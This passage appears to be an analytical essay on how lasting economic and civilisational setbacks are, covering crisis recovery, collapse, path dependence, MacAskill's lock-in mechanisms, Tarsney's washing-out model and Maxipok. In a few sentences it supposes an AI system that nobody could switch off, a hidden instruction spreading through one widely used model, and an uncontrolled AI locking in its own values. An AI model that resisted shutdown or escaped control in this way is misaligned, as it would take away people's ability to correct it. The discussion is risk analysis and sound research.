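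Cerra and Saxena (2017) extended the result to ordinary recessions in *Booms, Crises, and Recoveries*. In data from 160 countries, growth in the first year of recovery was about half a percentage point slower than in other years of expansion, and about 0.8 points slower after a banking crisis. Many economists expect unusually fast growth after a recession, because idle workers and factories can return to use. In 2009 the US Council of Economic Advisers predicted that American output would return to its old trend by 2011, but in 2014 output was still well below that trend. Cerra and Saxena think weak demand discourages investment, which leaves the economy with less capital later.

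A banking crisis with these losses is still classified as a recoverable setback, although it leaves a permanent gap in output. An economy that loses 10% of its output and then grows at 2% a year regains its old level in a little over five years, but it remains 10% below the path it was on. It therefore passes the first half of the test for output and fails the second. A calculation has to include the output lost because of this gap.

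In *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018), Cerra and Saxena write that countries don't typically have a boom before a crisis, which answers the objection that the old path was never sustainable. *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?* (2010) raises a more technical objection that is harder to dismiss. It re-analysed 99 countries from 1974 to 2001 and showed that standard estimates of how long such losses last are highly sensitive to the statistical model. The figures of 5%, 10% and 15% are therefore more useful as evidence that full catch-up is not automatic than as forecasts for a particular crisis.

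AI failures could resemble either kind of case. If an AI-controlled drone attack flattened a port, the owners could rebuild it and would have good reason to. If AI-assisted fraud made people stop trusting electronic payments, the damage might last longer, even though nothing physical had been destroyed.

### When no part of the world escapes

The bombed cities had help from places that escaped the bombing. About 80% of the cities in the Japanese study were almost untouched, and in Vietnam 70% of the bombs fell on 10% of the districts. Refugees had somewhere to wait, and governments had undamaged regions to tax. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* reports that even in Hiroshima, the bomb destroyed the centre but spared the outskirts, and within five years homes and businesses had returned to their prewar pattern. It attributes this mainly to people and firms wanting to be near one another.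 After a disaster that hit every city at once, there would be far fewer people and firms left to attract others.

The world wars are the closest historical test of recovery from a global shock. Miguel and Roland cite work by Organski and Kugler, who found that the economic effects of both wars tended to fade within 15 to 20 years, in both capitalist and socialist countries. This is encouraging, but North America's factories survived both wars and supplied much of the reconstruction.

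The country studies have the same weakness, because most of the crises that Cerra and Saxena studied struck while other countries were still lending money and buying exports. But output failed to catch up even with that help, so a worldwide crisis could easily do more lasting damage. The 2008 financial crisis offers limited evidence of this. World economic growth averaged 4.5% a year in 2000–07 and 3.8% in 2010–17. By 2017, that difference would have left the world economy about 5% smaller than if the earlier rate had resumed in 2010. Ageing populations and slower technical progress may explain part of the slowdown.

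AI makes it more likely that a setback will leave no part of the world unaffected, because a single model can run in thousands of organisations in every country, and a fault or hidden instruction in it could affect all of them on the same day. But a software failure, unlike a war, may leave people, buildings and machines intact. If engineers can restart the old systems by hand, recovery could take only weeks.

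Recovery also requires the cause to stop. Davis and Weinstein chose the bombing of Japan partly because it was clearly temporary. The heaviest raids took place within five months, and there were none after August 1945. A banking failure caused by faulty AI would also end once somebody replaced the software. But an AI system that nobody could switch off might keep doing damage while people tried to rebuild, and the history of bombed cities would then provide very little evidence about their chances.

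### Rebuilding from a few million survivors

The philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance that civilisation would eventually regain today's technology at well over 95%, even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people. That would leave 8 million survivors, roughly the world's population when farming began. He gives several reasons in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Societies have recovered from terrible losses before, including the Black Death and the bombing of Hiroshima. Several peoples invented farming independently, which suggests that it wasn't a fluke. The survivors would also start with much that early farmers lacked, such as high-yielding crops, metal tools and libraries.

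A population that eventually recovers from 8 million to 8 billion has to double about ten times, which takes around 700 years at 1% annual growth and around 7,000 years at 0.1%. Either would be a short delay on the impersonal view, but no one who lived through the catastrophe would still be alive when the population recovered.

Part of the case for optimism comes from Luisa Rodriguez, who studied how survivors of a collapse would feed and organise themselves. Even if only about 800,000 people were left, she thought it fairly unlikely that they would die out within a few decades, because stores of food and fuel would give them time to relearn how to live without modern supply chains. Skills that many people have, such as small-scale farming and improvising a power supply, would probably survive. But she was asking whether collapse would lead directly to extinction, and people could avoid that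 without ever rebuilding an industrial economy.

A catastrophe is much more likely to wipe out rare skills than common ones. If 99.9% of people died at random, a skill with a million practitioners would still have about a thousand. A skill with 500 practitioners would have a 61% chance of losing them all, and a lone survivor might be on a different continent from the people who needed the skill. Designing and making advanced computer chips depends on many rare skills. Written records would help, but much of today's knowledge exists only in digital form, and some drives start to lose data after a few years without power. The people rebuilding civilisation would have to rediscover some of the lost knowledge and develop advanced AI again.

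People who study collapse have further doubts. In a 2019 article, Luke Kemp compared civilisation to a badly built ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb, so that a fall from a greater height does more damage. Roman farmers could go on farming when the empire's administration failed, but most people in rich countries today have never grown a crop. Survivors would also have less of the easily mined coal that powered the first industrial revolution, a problem MacAskill takes seriously. And although farming began independently in several places, industrialisation did so only once, so we can't tell from its history how reliably it would happen again. Haydn Belfield, in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023), questions whether researchers can take recovery for granted, and whether the new society would be as good as the one that fell. A society that regained today's technology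 but not today's freedoms would meet MacAskill's criterion but fail the test for institutions.

MacAskill's figure is a considered judgement, since nobody has observed global industrial societies collapse and counted how often they recover. Recovery seems more likely than not, but it is much harder to say whether the chance of failure is 1%, 5% or 20%. On the impersonal view, if failing to recover would mean losing nearly the whole future, a 5% chance of failure is as bad as a 5% chance of extinction. In a billion-year future, that is 50,000 times as bad as a certain delay of a thousand years, and even a 1% chance would be 10,000 times as bad. Rounding "well over 95%" up to certainty therefore leaves out most of the expected loss.

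### Harms that build up without a single disaster

The examples so far have all involved one large event, after which one can watch for a recovery. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this leaves out accumulative risk, in which a series of smaller AI-related disruptions gradually weakens society until a further shock causes a collapse that it can't recover from. She contrasts this with the usual picture, decisive risk, in which a very powerful AI system suddenly causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under accumulative risk, society may recover locally after many of the disruptions and still become more fragile over time.

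Her main example is set in 2040. By then, AI-generated propaganda and fakes have made it hard for people to agree on facts, governments of all kinds watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Civilisation has survived all this when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. A society without these problems might have got through the blackout, but in this one, already unstable financial markets collapse, and people who no longer trust official information riot and resist efforts to restore order. Governments, busy with crises at home, fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

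A simple example shows how a series of recoverable harms could lead to collapse. Suppose that a society has 100 units of reserves, made up of spare equipment, trained engineers, money and public trust. Each AI incident uses up 20 units, and people replace 15 before the next one. Output returns to normal every time, so each incident looks like a recoverable setback. But after nine such cycles only 55 units are left, and a shock that requires 60, which society could have absorbed at the start, now causes a collapse. An analyst who judged each incident by how quickly output returned would have classified all nine correctly but missed the decline in reserves.

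The result depends on how much people repair between incidents. If they replaced all 20 units, the tenth incident would be no more dangerous than the first, and if each incident frightened them into replacing 25, society would grow safer. Kasirzadeh describes how one kind of harm can worsen another, but she doesn't measure whether reserves are falling in practice. She says researchers still need to build and test models of these effects.

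She also answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can disrupt the rest. This is good evidence that harm can spread, but weaker evidence that society wouldn't recover, since the same connections spread vaccines and money. Her reply is stronger when combined with the evidence from bombed cities, because a crisis that reached every country would leave few unharmed places to send help.

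Harms can also build up without any collapse. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life, because people are adding unpredictable systems to infrastructure that is already complicated and tightly connected. Each accident might cost millions or billions of dollars, far less than a national catastrophe, but enough of them could together cost more than the benefits of AI are worth. Cerra and Saxena see something similar in poor countries, which fall further behind rich ones because their recessions are deeper and more frequent. If a country loses 10% of its output three separate times and never makes up the losses, its output ends up 27% below its original path.

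An expected-value calculation can handle the accidents Jackson describes by adding up their harms. Simple addition fails for accumulative risk, because the harm from each incident depends on how many came before and how well people repaired the damage. Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. These bodies would need to track reserves as well as output, for instance whether a power company has replaced its spare transformers and whether its staff can still run the grid without AI. She does not specify where the dangerous thresholds lie, so even with good monitoring, the bodies might learn that a society was becoming more fragile but not how many more incidents it could survive.

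## Judging which early choices would last

During the Second World War, the US government stopped firms from raising wages but let them improve benefits. Firms that needed workers began to offer health insurance, unions and employees came to expect it, and more firms followed. The wage controls ended soon after the war, but many Americans still get their health insurance through an employer. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) takes this example from the political scientist Jacob Hacker. The country kept this system as it grew richer, so checking whether population and output had recovered would not reveal the lasting effect of the temporary controls.

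Choices people make because of temporary conditions can persist long after those conditions change, as Puffert explains in *Path Dependence*. So even when society recovers from a setback, an analyst has to ask which of the choices made during it would last, and for how long.

### How early events decide later ones

The mathematician George Pólya studied an urn model that makes the idea exact. The urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw is equally likely to be red or white. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one white, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3.

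Consider four draws that produce three reds and then a white. The probability of that sequence is

$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac34\times\frac15=\frac1{20}$$

If the white comes first, the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Three reds and a white can come in four orders, so the chance of getting them in some order is 4/20, or one in five. In general, the chance of drawing exactly $k$ reds in $n$ draws is

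$$\binom{n}{k}\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The answer doesn't depend on $k$, so every number of reds from 0 to $n$ is equally likely. As the draws continue, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The early draws largely determine the final share of reds. The first draw moves the share from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. On average, the first ten draws remove five-sixths of the initial uncertainty about the final share, measured by its variance, and the first hundred remove 98%.

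Page prefers to keep the term "path dependence" for processes in which the order of past events matters as well as their totals. The order of past draws from the urn has no effect on the next one. Three reds and a white, for example, leave the same balls in the urn whatever order they came in. Most writers use the term more broadly, and in their sense the urn is path-dependent because different early draws lead to lasting differences in the colors' shares. An early red matters more than a late one because it can influence more of the later draws.

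A small change to the rules removes the lasting effect. If the person returns each ball with one of the opposite colour, the share of reds always ends up at 50%. Early draws still affect the next few draws, but not the long run. Page suggests the settlement of the American West may have been like this. The discovery of gold in California affected which regions grew first, but people would eventually have moved there anyway.

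The ergodic theorem gives conditions under which a process's starting point stops mattering in the long run. The process must have a fixed, finite number of possible states, the chances of moving between them must stay constant, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route. Suppose a democracy has a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 2% chance of becoming a democracy. In the long run, the country will spend a third of its years under dictatorship, whichever way it started. But if a new technology cut the chance of leaving dictatorship to zero, the first dictatorship would be permanent. Anyone who claims that an early choice will last forever therefore has to explain which of the theorem's conditions fails.

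In the 1980s the economists Brian Arthur and Paul David used path dependence to explain how one technology prevails over another. In Pólya's urn, the chance of drawing a colour equals its share of the balls, so a mixture of colours can last. *On "badly behaved" dynamics* (Dosi and Kaniovski, 1994) applies more general urn models to technological change, where a leading product may attract a larger share of new buyers than its current market share.

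Suppose hospitals choose one at a time between two AI systems, A and B. Half of them value A ten points above B, and the other half value B ten points above A. Each hospital that already uses a system makes it worth one point more to the next buyer, because trained staff and compatible records are easier to find. At first every hospital buys the system it prefers. But once A is 11 users ahead, even hospitals that prefer B choose A, and no one buys B again. On average it takes 121 purchases for one system to get that far ahead, and which system does so is random.

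David's best-known example was the QWERTY keyboard. He argued that it had survived because typists had already learned it, even though the rival Dvorak layout was faster. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was weak. They also argued that lock-in to a much worse product should be rare in markets, because the owner of a much better one can profit by selling it cheaply at first or paying for people to retrain.

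That argument seems a good reason to doubt many stories about inferior technologies, but it depends on somebody profiting from the switch. A dictator would lose by giving up power, and people who haven't been born can't pay him to leave. Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* that political developments can begin with small events and become almost impossible to reverse.

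Early events may have no lasting effect even when a process is strongly self-reinforcing. Page describes an urn in which drawing either colour makes that colour more likely to be drawn again, but one colour multiplies so much faster that it always comes to dominate. If one way of organising society had a similar advantage over every other, the world would eventually adopt it whatever people chose this century.

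### What could make a choice permanent

MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the effects of some choices made this century could last as long as civilisation does. He wrote the essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He accepts that almost nothing has lasted that long so far, but compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. In the past, rulers died, failed to control what their successors valued, and lost power to rebels, foreign armies and new inventions. He thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, could remove these obstacles to lasting control within years or decades.

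He takes his definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Society can keep changing after lock-in, but only within a much narrower range.

**Institutions that AGI enforces.** A dominant government could train an AGI to uphold a constitution, put it in charge of police and military robots, and store copies in many places. Officials could periodically reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted from its goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do. Such institutions would last because nobody would have to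 rely on successors to interpret them. A foreign power could still destroy them, and they would also fail if the original AGI found a loophole or had been given the wrong goals, which might then persist.

**Immortal rulers.** Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but she died after five years on the throne, and her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass. A ruler who never aged wouldn't have this problem. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind onto computers in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. Outsiders could still defeat such a regime, and the ruler could change his goals. The copies might also turn on one another, since the original Stalin didn't trust his colleagues.

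**The design of new beings.** Each generation now grows up with somewhat different values from the last. If most future minds are AI systems, their makers can choose their values, and parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictator could then have subjects who sincerely supported him, so he wouldn't need to watch them. Even without a dictator, a society could make its moral mistakes permanent by designing everyone to share them. Makers who disagreed with one another, or who left new minds free to reach their own conclusions, would weaken this lock-in.

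People may become able to edit their own beliefs and desires precisely. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and a party loyalist could prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. The same tools could undo the change, but a person who had also added a desire to stay that way would never want to reverse it. This matters most for people who hold power for a very long time, since others could otherwise outvote or outlive them.

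**Concentration of power.** Hitler and Pol Pot purged their rivals, but foreign armies removed them. A world government or a single dominant country would face no such threat. AGI could create such a power if it speeds up research so much that a small lead soon becomes decisive. A world dictator might give up power or think hard about ethics, but MacAskill considers this unlikely, since the dictator wouldn't have to let anyone argue with him. MacAskill also thinks that people who seize power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

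Distances between stars are so great that a group that settles a star system may be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. If so, the first division of space could last indefinitely. Giving star systems to whoever reached them first would favour the most powerful groups at the time, while auctioning them would favour the richest. The division could still change if later owners traded or gave away their stars, or if someone invented a weapon that made attack easy, as happened with castles. MacAskill expects such inventions to stop eventually, once people have discovered nearly everything useful.

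A regime wouldn't need all these technologies from the beginning. A government that could hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage had a 5% chance of failure, the regime would have a one in four chance of lasting a billion years, because it would need to survive only 27 stages. If that chance halved at each stage, the regime would have about a 90% chance of lasting forever. But with a constant 20% chance of failure at each stage, its chance of lasting a billion years would be only about one in 400.

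The timing of a setback therefore matters a great deal. If a banking collapse in 1930 brought a dictator to power, he would eventually die, however well he had entrenched himself. But a dictator who took power after a similar collapse ten years before AGI might still be in power when technology arrived that could keep him there, even if output recovered just as quickly.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, and that most of this reduction will come from things other than human extinction or AI takeover. He supports this with arguments about mechanisms, since there is no record of such events to count. Each mechanism is plausible on its own, but most require people to control very capable AI systems reliably for a very long time. Anyone who doubts that people could do this should also doubt that a human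 ruler could lock in the values he intended, though an uncontrolled AI could still lock in its own.

### Whether effects wash out

Many people think that nearly all effects fade over time, so that only extinction could predictably change the distant future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney uses a model to test how much this would matter to the view that distant effects should mainly determine what we do. He imagines a philanthropist who can spend $1 million either on health programmes in poor countries, which would add about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on work that slightly raises the chance that civilisation will exist in a thousand years.

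In the model, later events can erase the second benefit. Humanity might survive the next thousand years thanks to her money and then die out anyway. Or it might die out in the next thousand years, and another intelligent species might eventually take its place. After either event, it no longer matters to the state of the world whether her project succeeded. If civilisation stays on Earth, the project's value is

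$$EV=p\,v\int_0^{T}e^{-rt}\,dt\approx\frac{p\,v}{r}$$

Here $p$ is the increase in the chance of success, $v$ is the yearly value of success, $T$ is the time until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and $r$ is the yearly rate of events that would erase the effect. The approximation holds when effects usually disappear long before $T$.

If an effect has a 1% chance of being erased each year, it lasts 100 years on average. Its expected value is about 100 years' worth of benefit, whether civilisation lasts ten thousand years or a billion. The next table applies the formula to other rates.

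| Yearly chance of erasure | Average life of the effect | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Time by which 99% of its value has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | Under 0.01% | 461 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% | 4,605 years |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% | 46,052 years |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 99.9% | 4.6 million years |

An effect also ends when the same change would have happened anyway. If a country bans AI surveillance in 2030 but would otherwise have banned it in 2045, the ban adds only 15 years of privacy, even if it is never repealed. In the earlier example of a country that moves between democracy and dictatorship, the yearly chances of switching in each direction, 1% and 2%, add up. The advantage of starting as a democracy therefore shrinks by 3% a year and lasts about 33 years on average.

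Tarsney deliberately chose figures that were unfavourable to the long-term project, including a $p$ of only two in 100 trillion. If civilisation never leaves the Solar System, the project beats the health programmes only if the yearly rate of erasure is below about 1.2 in 100 million. If civilisation spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the threshold rises to about 1.35 in 10,000, because a lasting effect becomes more valuable as the settled region grows. The Solar System threshold depends heavily on his pessimistic assumptions. If $p$ were one in 10 billion, and life in the Solar System eventually became 100 times as valuable as it is now, the project would beat the health programmes even at an erasure rate of 0.6% a year.

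Tarsney expects higher rates of erasure for efforts to reform institutions or values than for efforts to prevent extinction, because other people can more easily undo a reform or achieve it later. Most of history fits this expectation. MacAskill's mechanisms are reasons to expect the rate of erasure to fall sharply after AGI. The two positions are compatible if a reform made today usually fades, but one that is still in place when lock-in becomes possible lasts for a very long time.

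Someone who can't decide between them shouldn't simply pick the likelier rate. Suppose that a reform has a 99% chance of facing a 1% yearly rate of erasure and a 1% chance of facing a rate of one in a million. Its expected life is

$$0.99\times100+0.01\times1{,}000{,}000\approx10{,}100\text{ years}$$

That is about a hundred times as long as under the likelier rate alone, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case. Tarsney finds that uncertainty strengthens the case for long-term projects in the same way, but he is uneasy because, in some versions of his model, most of a project's advantage could depend on possibilities with a joint probability of around one in a billion billion. A 1% chance of lock-in is much higher than that, and people routinely insure against less likely events, but the conclusion becomes harder to accept as the probability shrinks.

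Washing out matters much less on a person-affecting view, because an effect that lasts 100 years on average will outlast most people alive today.

### Maxipok and the futures in between

Bostrom's 2013 paper proposed a rule called Maxipok for people who want to do the most good impartially. Under this rule, they should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against Maxipok in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026).

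They imagine that terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate the risk, but its permanent authoritarian controls would make the future 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the world government because a future worth 95% of what it could have been is still an OK outcome. Expected value favours doing without it. To show why, they divide the effect of an action into two parts:

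$$\Delta EV=(P_x-P_b)K_b+P_x(K_x-K_b)$$

$P_b$ is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe without the action, and $P_x$ is the chance with it. $K_b$ and $K_x$ are the values of the future without and with the action, given that humanity avoids catastrophe. If the best future here is worth 100, the first part, the gain in safety, is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1. The second, the loss from a worse future, is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government therefore lowers expected value by four points. If the risk of extinction had been 10%, the gain in safety would have been ten points, and the world government would have raised expected value by five.

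Maxipok would give the right answer if the second part were always close to zero. This would follow from an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, which holds that the future will almost certainly be either near-worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do could produce anything in between. They consider three arguments for it.

Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would get closer to the best course over time. If so, a 5% loss would eventually correct itself. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what was right and not care, or might avoid learning it so as not to change his mind. Very rich people might spend most of their wealth on moral causes once they ran out of useful things to buy for themselves, but mistaken moral beliefs could lead them to fill the galaxy with temples to their favourite god.

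Another argument is that there may be a limit to how good the future can be. If 100 billion free and happy people would come close to that limit, most futures in which humanity survives might do so too. But on this argument there is no similar limit to how bad the future could be, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Even a tiny chance of a hell spread across $10^{22}$ star systems could then make human survival bad in expectation, so the argument hardly supports a rule in favour of survival.

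The last argument is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other. If only happiness matters, for example, one arrangement of matter would produce the most happiness per unit of energy, and a civilisation that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical signal, and pleasure may work similarly. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about the claim but argue that Dichotomy would be false even if the claim were true. Different groups might control different parts of space, and if those with the best values held 30% of it, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum. People could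 also try to raise that share without preventing any existential catastrophe.

Someone who rejects Dichotomy could still defend Maxipok by arguing that the effects of everything except existential catastrophe eventually fade. But by the same reasoning, the effects of an AI takeover should fade too, if AI systems built the replacement civilisation that Barnett expects. The argument would support preventing the end of all civilisation that began with humans, a much narrower aim than Bostrom's.

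Even human extinction may not leave this part of the universe empty. MacAskill thinks there is a better than even chance that another species on Earth would eventually develop civilisation, and about an even chance that aliens would settle the region if none did. The region would then have only about a one in four chance of staying empty. If the replacements were as good as humans on average, preventing extinction would have about a quarter of the long-term value people usually assign to it. These are guesses, but they weaken the claim that extinction is the only event with certain long-term effects.

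Maxipok's defenders can reply that Bostrom called it at best a rule of thumb, and one counterexample doesn't refute a rule of thumb. A fair test would compare how often people make good decisions using Maxipok and using an alternative. MacAskill and Assadi's alternative is to pay attention to any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, but few people could tell which decisions those are.

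Defenders can also accept a weaker form of Dichotomy and suggest that most kinds of lock-in that lead away from the best futures would destroy over 90% of the future's value. Those would already count as existential catastrophes, so preventing them would fall under Maxipok. This seems plausible for a sadistic world dictator, but much less so for a slightly unfair division of space or a constitution that is a little too hard to amend. If resources were divided among a vast number of groups, their good and bad choices might average out, making most surviving futures similarly valuable. But this would require the groups to choose fairly independently, and a few companies training most of the world's AI systems could influence them all in the same direction.

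The most practical defence of Maxipok is that rivals can agree on it more easily than on anything more ambitious. The US and China both want to avoid extinction, but they disagree about which values should shape the next thousand years, and either might see efforts to improve those values as an attempt to seize control. This is a good reason for governments to begin with shared dangers. But an agreement to prevent extinction may itself create powerful institutions, and in the world government example the negotiators would have to weigh a one-point reduction in risk against a permanent 5% loss.

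## Pricing a setback in a growing economy

A setback can leave a lasting loss without locking anything in. After the banking crises that Cerra and Saxena studied, output usually began to grow again but stayed below its old path. People who stress compounding think such losses are far larger than they look, because the gap grows along with the economy. If a setback cuts a $90,000 income by 5%, the loss is $4,500 in the first year. After a century of 2% growth, the same 5% comes to about $32,600 a year.

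The arithmetic is right, but whoever loses the $32,600 will still have about $619,000 a year to live on. The compounding argument depends on whether that loss is worse than losing $4,500 out of $90,000.

### The present value of lost output

The present value of a loss is the total of what it takes away in every future year, after discounting. Suppose that output is $Y$ a year and would grow at rate $g$. A setback removes a share $s$ of it, and the gap then closes at rate $k$, so after $t$ years the economy is still missing a share $se^{-kt}$. The output missing at that point is $sYe^{gt}e^{-kt}$, and discounting at rate $r$ multiplies it by $e^{-rt}$. The total is

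$$PV=\int_0^\infty sY\,e^{-(r-g+k)t}\,dt=\frac{sY}{r-g+k}$$

Suppose the failure of a widely used AI system cuts output by 5%, the discount rate is 4% and growth is 2%. If the gap never closes, the loss is 5% divided by 2% (the discount rate minus growth), or 2.5 years of current output. If the gap closes at 10% a year, halving about every seven years, the loss is 5% divided by 12%, or about 0.42 years. Counting only the first year's loss, 0.05 years of output, understates the total by a factor of 50 in the first case and about 8 in the second.

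The next table gives the cost of the same 5% setback, in years of current output, for other rates.

| Discount rate minus growth | Gap never closes | Gap closes at 2% a year | Gap closes at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.45 |
| 2 points | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| 3 points | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.38 |

The choice of discount rate, which economists dispute, has little effect on the estimated loss if the economy recovers quickly, but a large effect if the gap in output is permanent. With a permanent gap, the total discounted loss is infinite if the growth rate is at least as high as the discount rate.

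Both losses cost more than their headline size mainly because they last for more than one year. Without growth, the permanent loss would cost 1.25 years of output instead of 2.5, and the loss that closes at 10% a year would cost 0.36 years instead of 0.42. Growth therefore doubles the cost of the permanent loss and adds about a sixth to the other.

A growth effect can do as much harm as a visible disaster. At these rates, all future output is worth 50 years of current output if growth is 2%, and 47.6 years if it is 1.9%. A permanent fall in growth of 0.1 percentage points therefore reduces the total by about 2.4 years of current output, nearly as much as the permanent 5% loss, even though output is only 0.1% lower after one year and few people would notice. The loss is this large only if the slowdown is permanent. If growth returned to 2% after ten years, output would stay about 1% below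 its old path and the loss would be about 0.45 years. Nobody can distinguish a ten-year slowdown from a permanent one while it is happening, so an analyst who treats a setback as a growth effect should say how long the slowdown would last and why.

### How quickly the gap closes

Economists use the same reasoning to value research. Marginal Revolution's *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), a blog post on a paper by Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, gives the simplest version. If all growth in output per worker comes from innovation, a year of innovation raises output by 1.8% permanently. At a discount rate of 5%, that gain is worth 0.018/0.05, or 0.36 of a year's output. Innovation costs about 2.7% of a year's output, so the benefit is 13.3 times the cost. In the paper, Jones and Summers (2022) also consider complications such as imitation and slow diffusion, and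 still find that the benefits are many times the cost.

By the same calculation, a setback that stopped all innovation for a year would cost 0.36 years of output, minus the 2.7% saved. This leaves out later growth, but if output kept growing at 1.8% a year afterwards, the loss would be 0.56 years of output. Both figures assume that nobody ever makes up the missing research.

In *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (2022), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson doubts that assumption. He argues that the percentage gain from extra research shrinks towards zero over time. Researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so extra work this year leaves harder ones for next year. By the same reasoning, ideas missed because of a setback should still be fairly easy to find when research resumes.

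His growth equation makes it possible to estimate how fast the gap would close:

$$g_A=\text{constant}\times L^{\lambda}A^{\phi-1}$$

Here $A$ is productivity, $g_A$ is its growth rate and $L$ is the number of researchers. $\lambda$ reflects how much extra researchers duplicate one another's work, and $\phi$ reflects how much past progress makes further progress harder. Davidson takes $\lambda=0.75$ and $\phi=-1.4$ from a study of American research since 1930, which implies that ideas become about five times as hard to find each time productivity doubles. With the same number of researchers, productivity that is 1% below its path grows about 2.4% faster than usual. If the usual rate is 1% a year, it grows by 1.024% instead, which closes about 2.4% of the gap each year and halves it in 29 years. With $k$ at 2.4%, the 5% setback costs about 1.1 years of output, less than half the cost of a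 permanent loss.

This kind of repair works only for missing ideas, and only if the number of researchers doesn't fall, though a poorer country may employ fewer of them. Easy inventions don't fix courts or banks that have stopped working. Davidson also expects productivity growth to slow as the world's population levels off, and the gap would then close more slowly. The crises in which output never caught up suggest that $k$ is close to zero for some setbacks.

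AI that could do research would change the calculation in a way that depends on whether research today affects when it arrives. Davidson points out that if such a technology arrives on the same date regardless, extra research today is less valuable, because the technology would soon have found the ideas anyway. If today's research brings the date forward, the benefit could be more than 100 times his main estimate. So a recession five years before such AI might do little lasting economic harm unless it delayed the AI, in which case the harm could be large. Davidson adds that if Open Philanthropy expected such a technology this century, it would still rather spend money on reducing the technology's risks than on speeding it up.

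### Whether growth makes a loss matter more

So far the discount rate and the growth rate have been separate numbers, which an analyst could change one at a time. In standard theory they are linked. Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, gives the usual formula, which matches HM Treasury's except that it has no allowance for catastrophes:

$$r=p+cg$$

Here $p$ is impatience, and $c$, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. HM Treasury sets $c$ at 1, which makes an extra pound worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If $c$ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

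Suppose that $c$ is the same at every income and that someone who consumes $C$ loses a small share $s$ of it. The person loses $sC$ pounds, and each is worth $C^{-c}$ in welfare, so the harm is $sC^{1-c}$. As before, $C$ grows at rate $g$ and the gap closes at rate $k$, but now the only discounting is for impatience. In years of current consumption, the total harm is

$$\frac{s}{p+(c-1)g+k}$$

Putting $r=p+cg$ into the present-value formula gives the same result, so the two agree as long as the discount rate moves with growth.

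When $c$ is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, growth doesn't change how bad the loss is. The loss gets larger in dollars every year, but each dollar matters proportionally less, so losing 5% is equally bad for rich and poor. When $c$ is above 1, faster growth makes the loss matter less. With $c$ at 2, losing $32,600 out of $652,000 is only about a seventh as bad as losing $4,500 out of $90,000.

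The next table shows the cost of a permanent 5% loss, measured in years of current output. All columns use a 4% discount rate when growth is 2%, but they differ in what happens to that rate when growth changes.

| Growth | Discount rate stays at 4% | c = 0.5, p = 3% | c = 1, p = 2% | c = 2, p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 16.7 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 2% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
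| 3% | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

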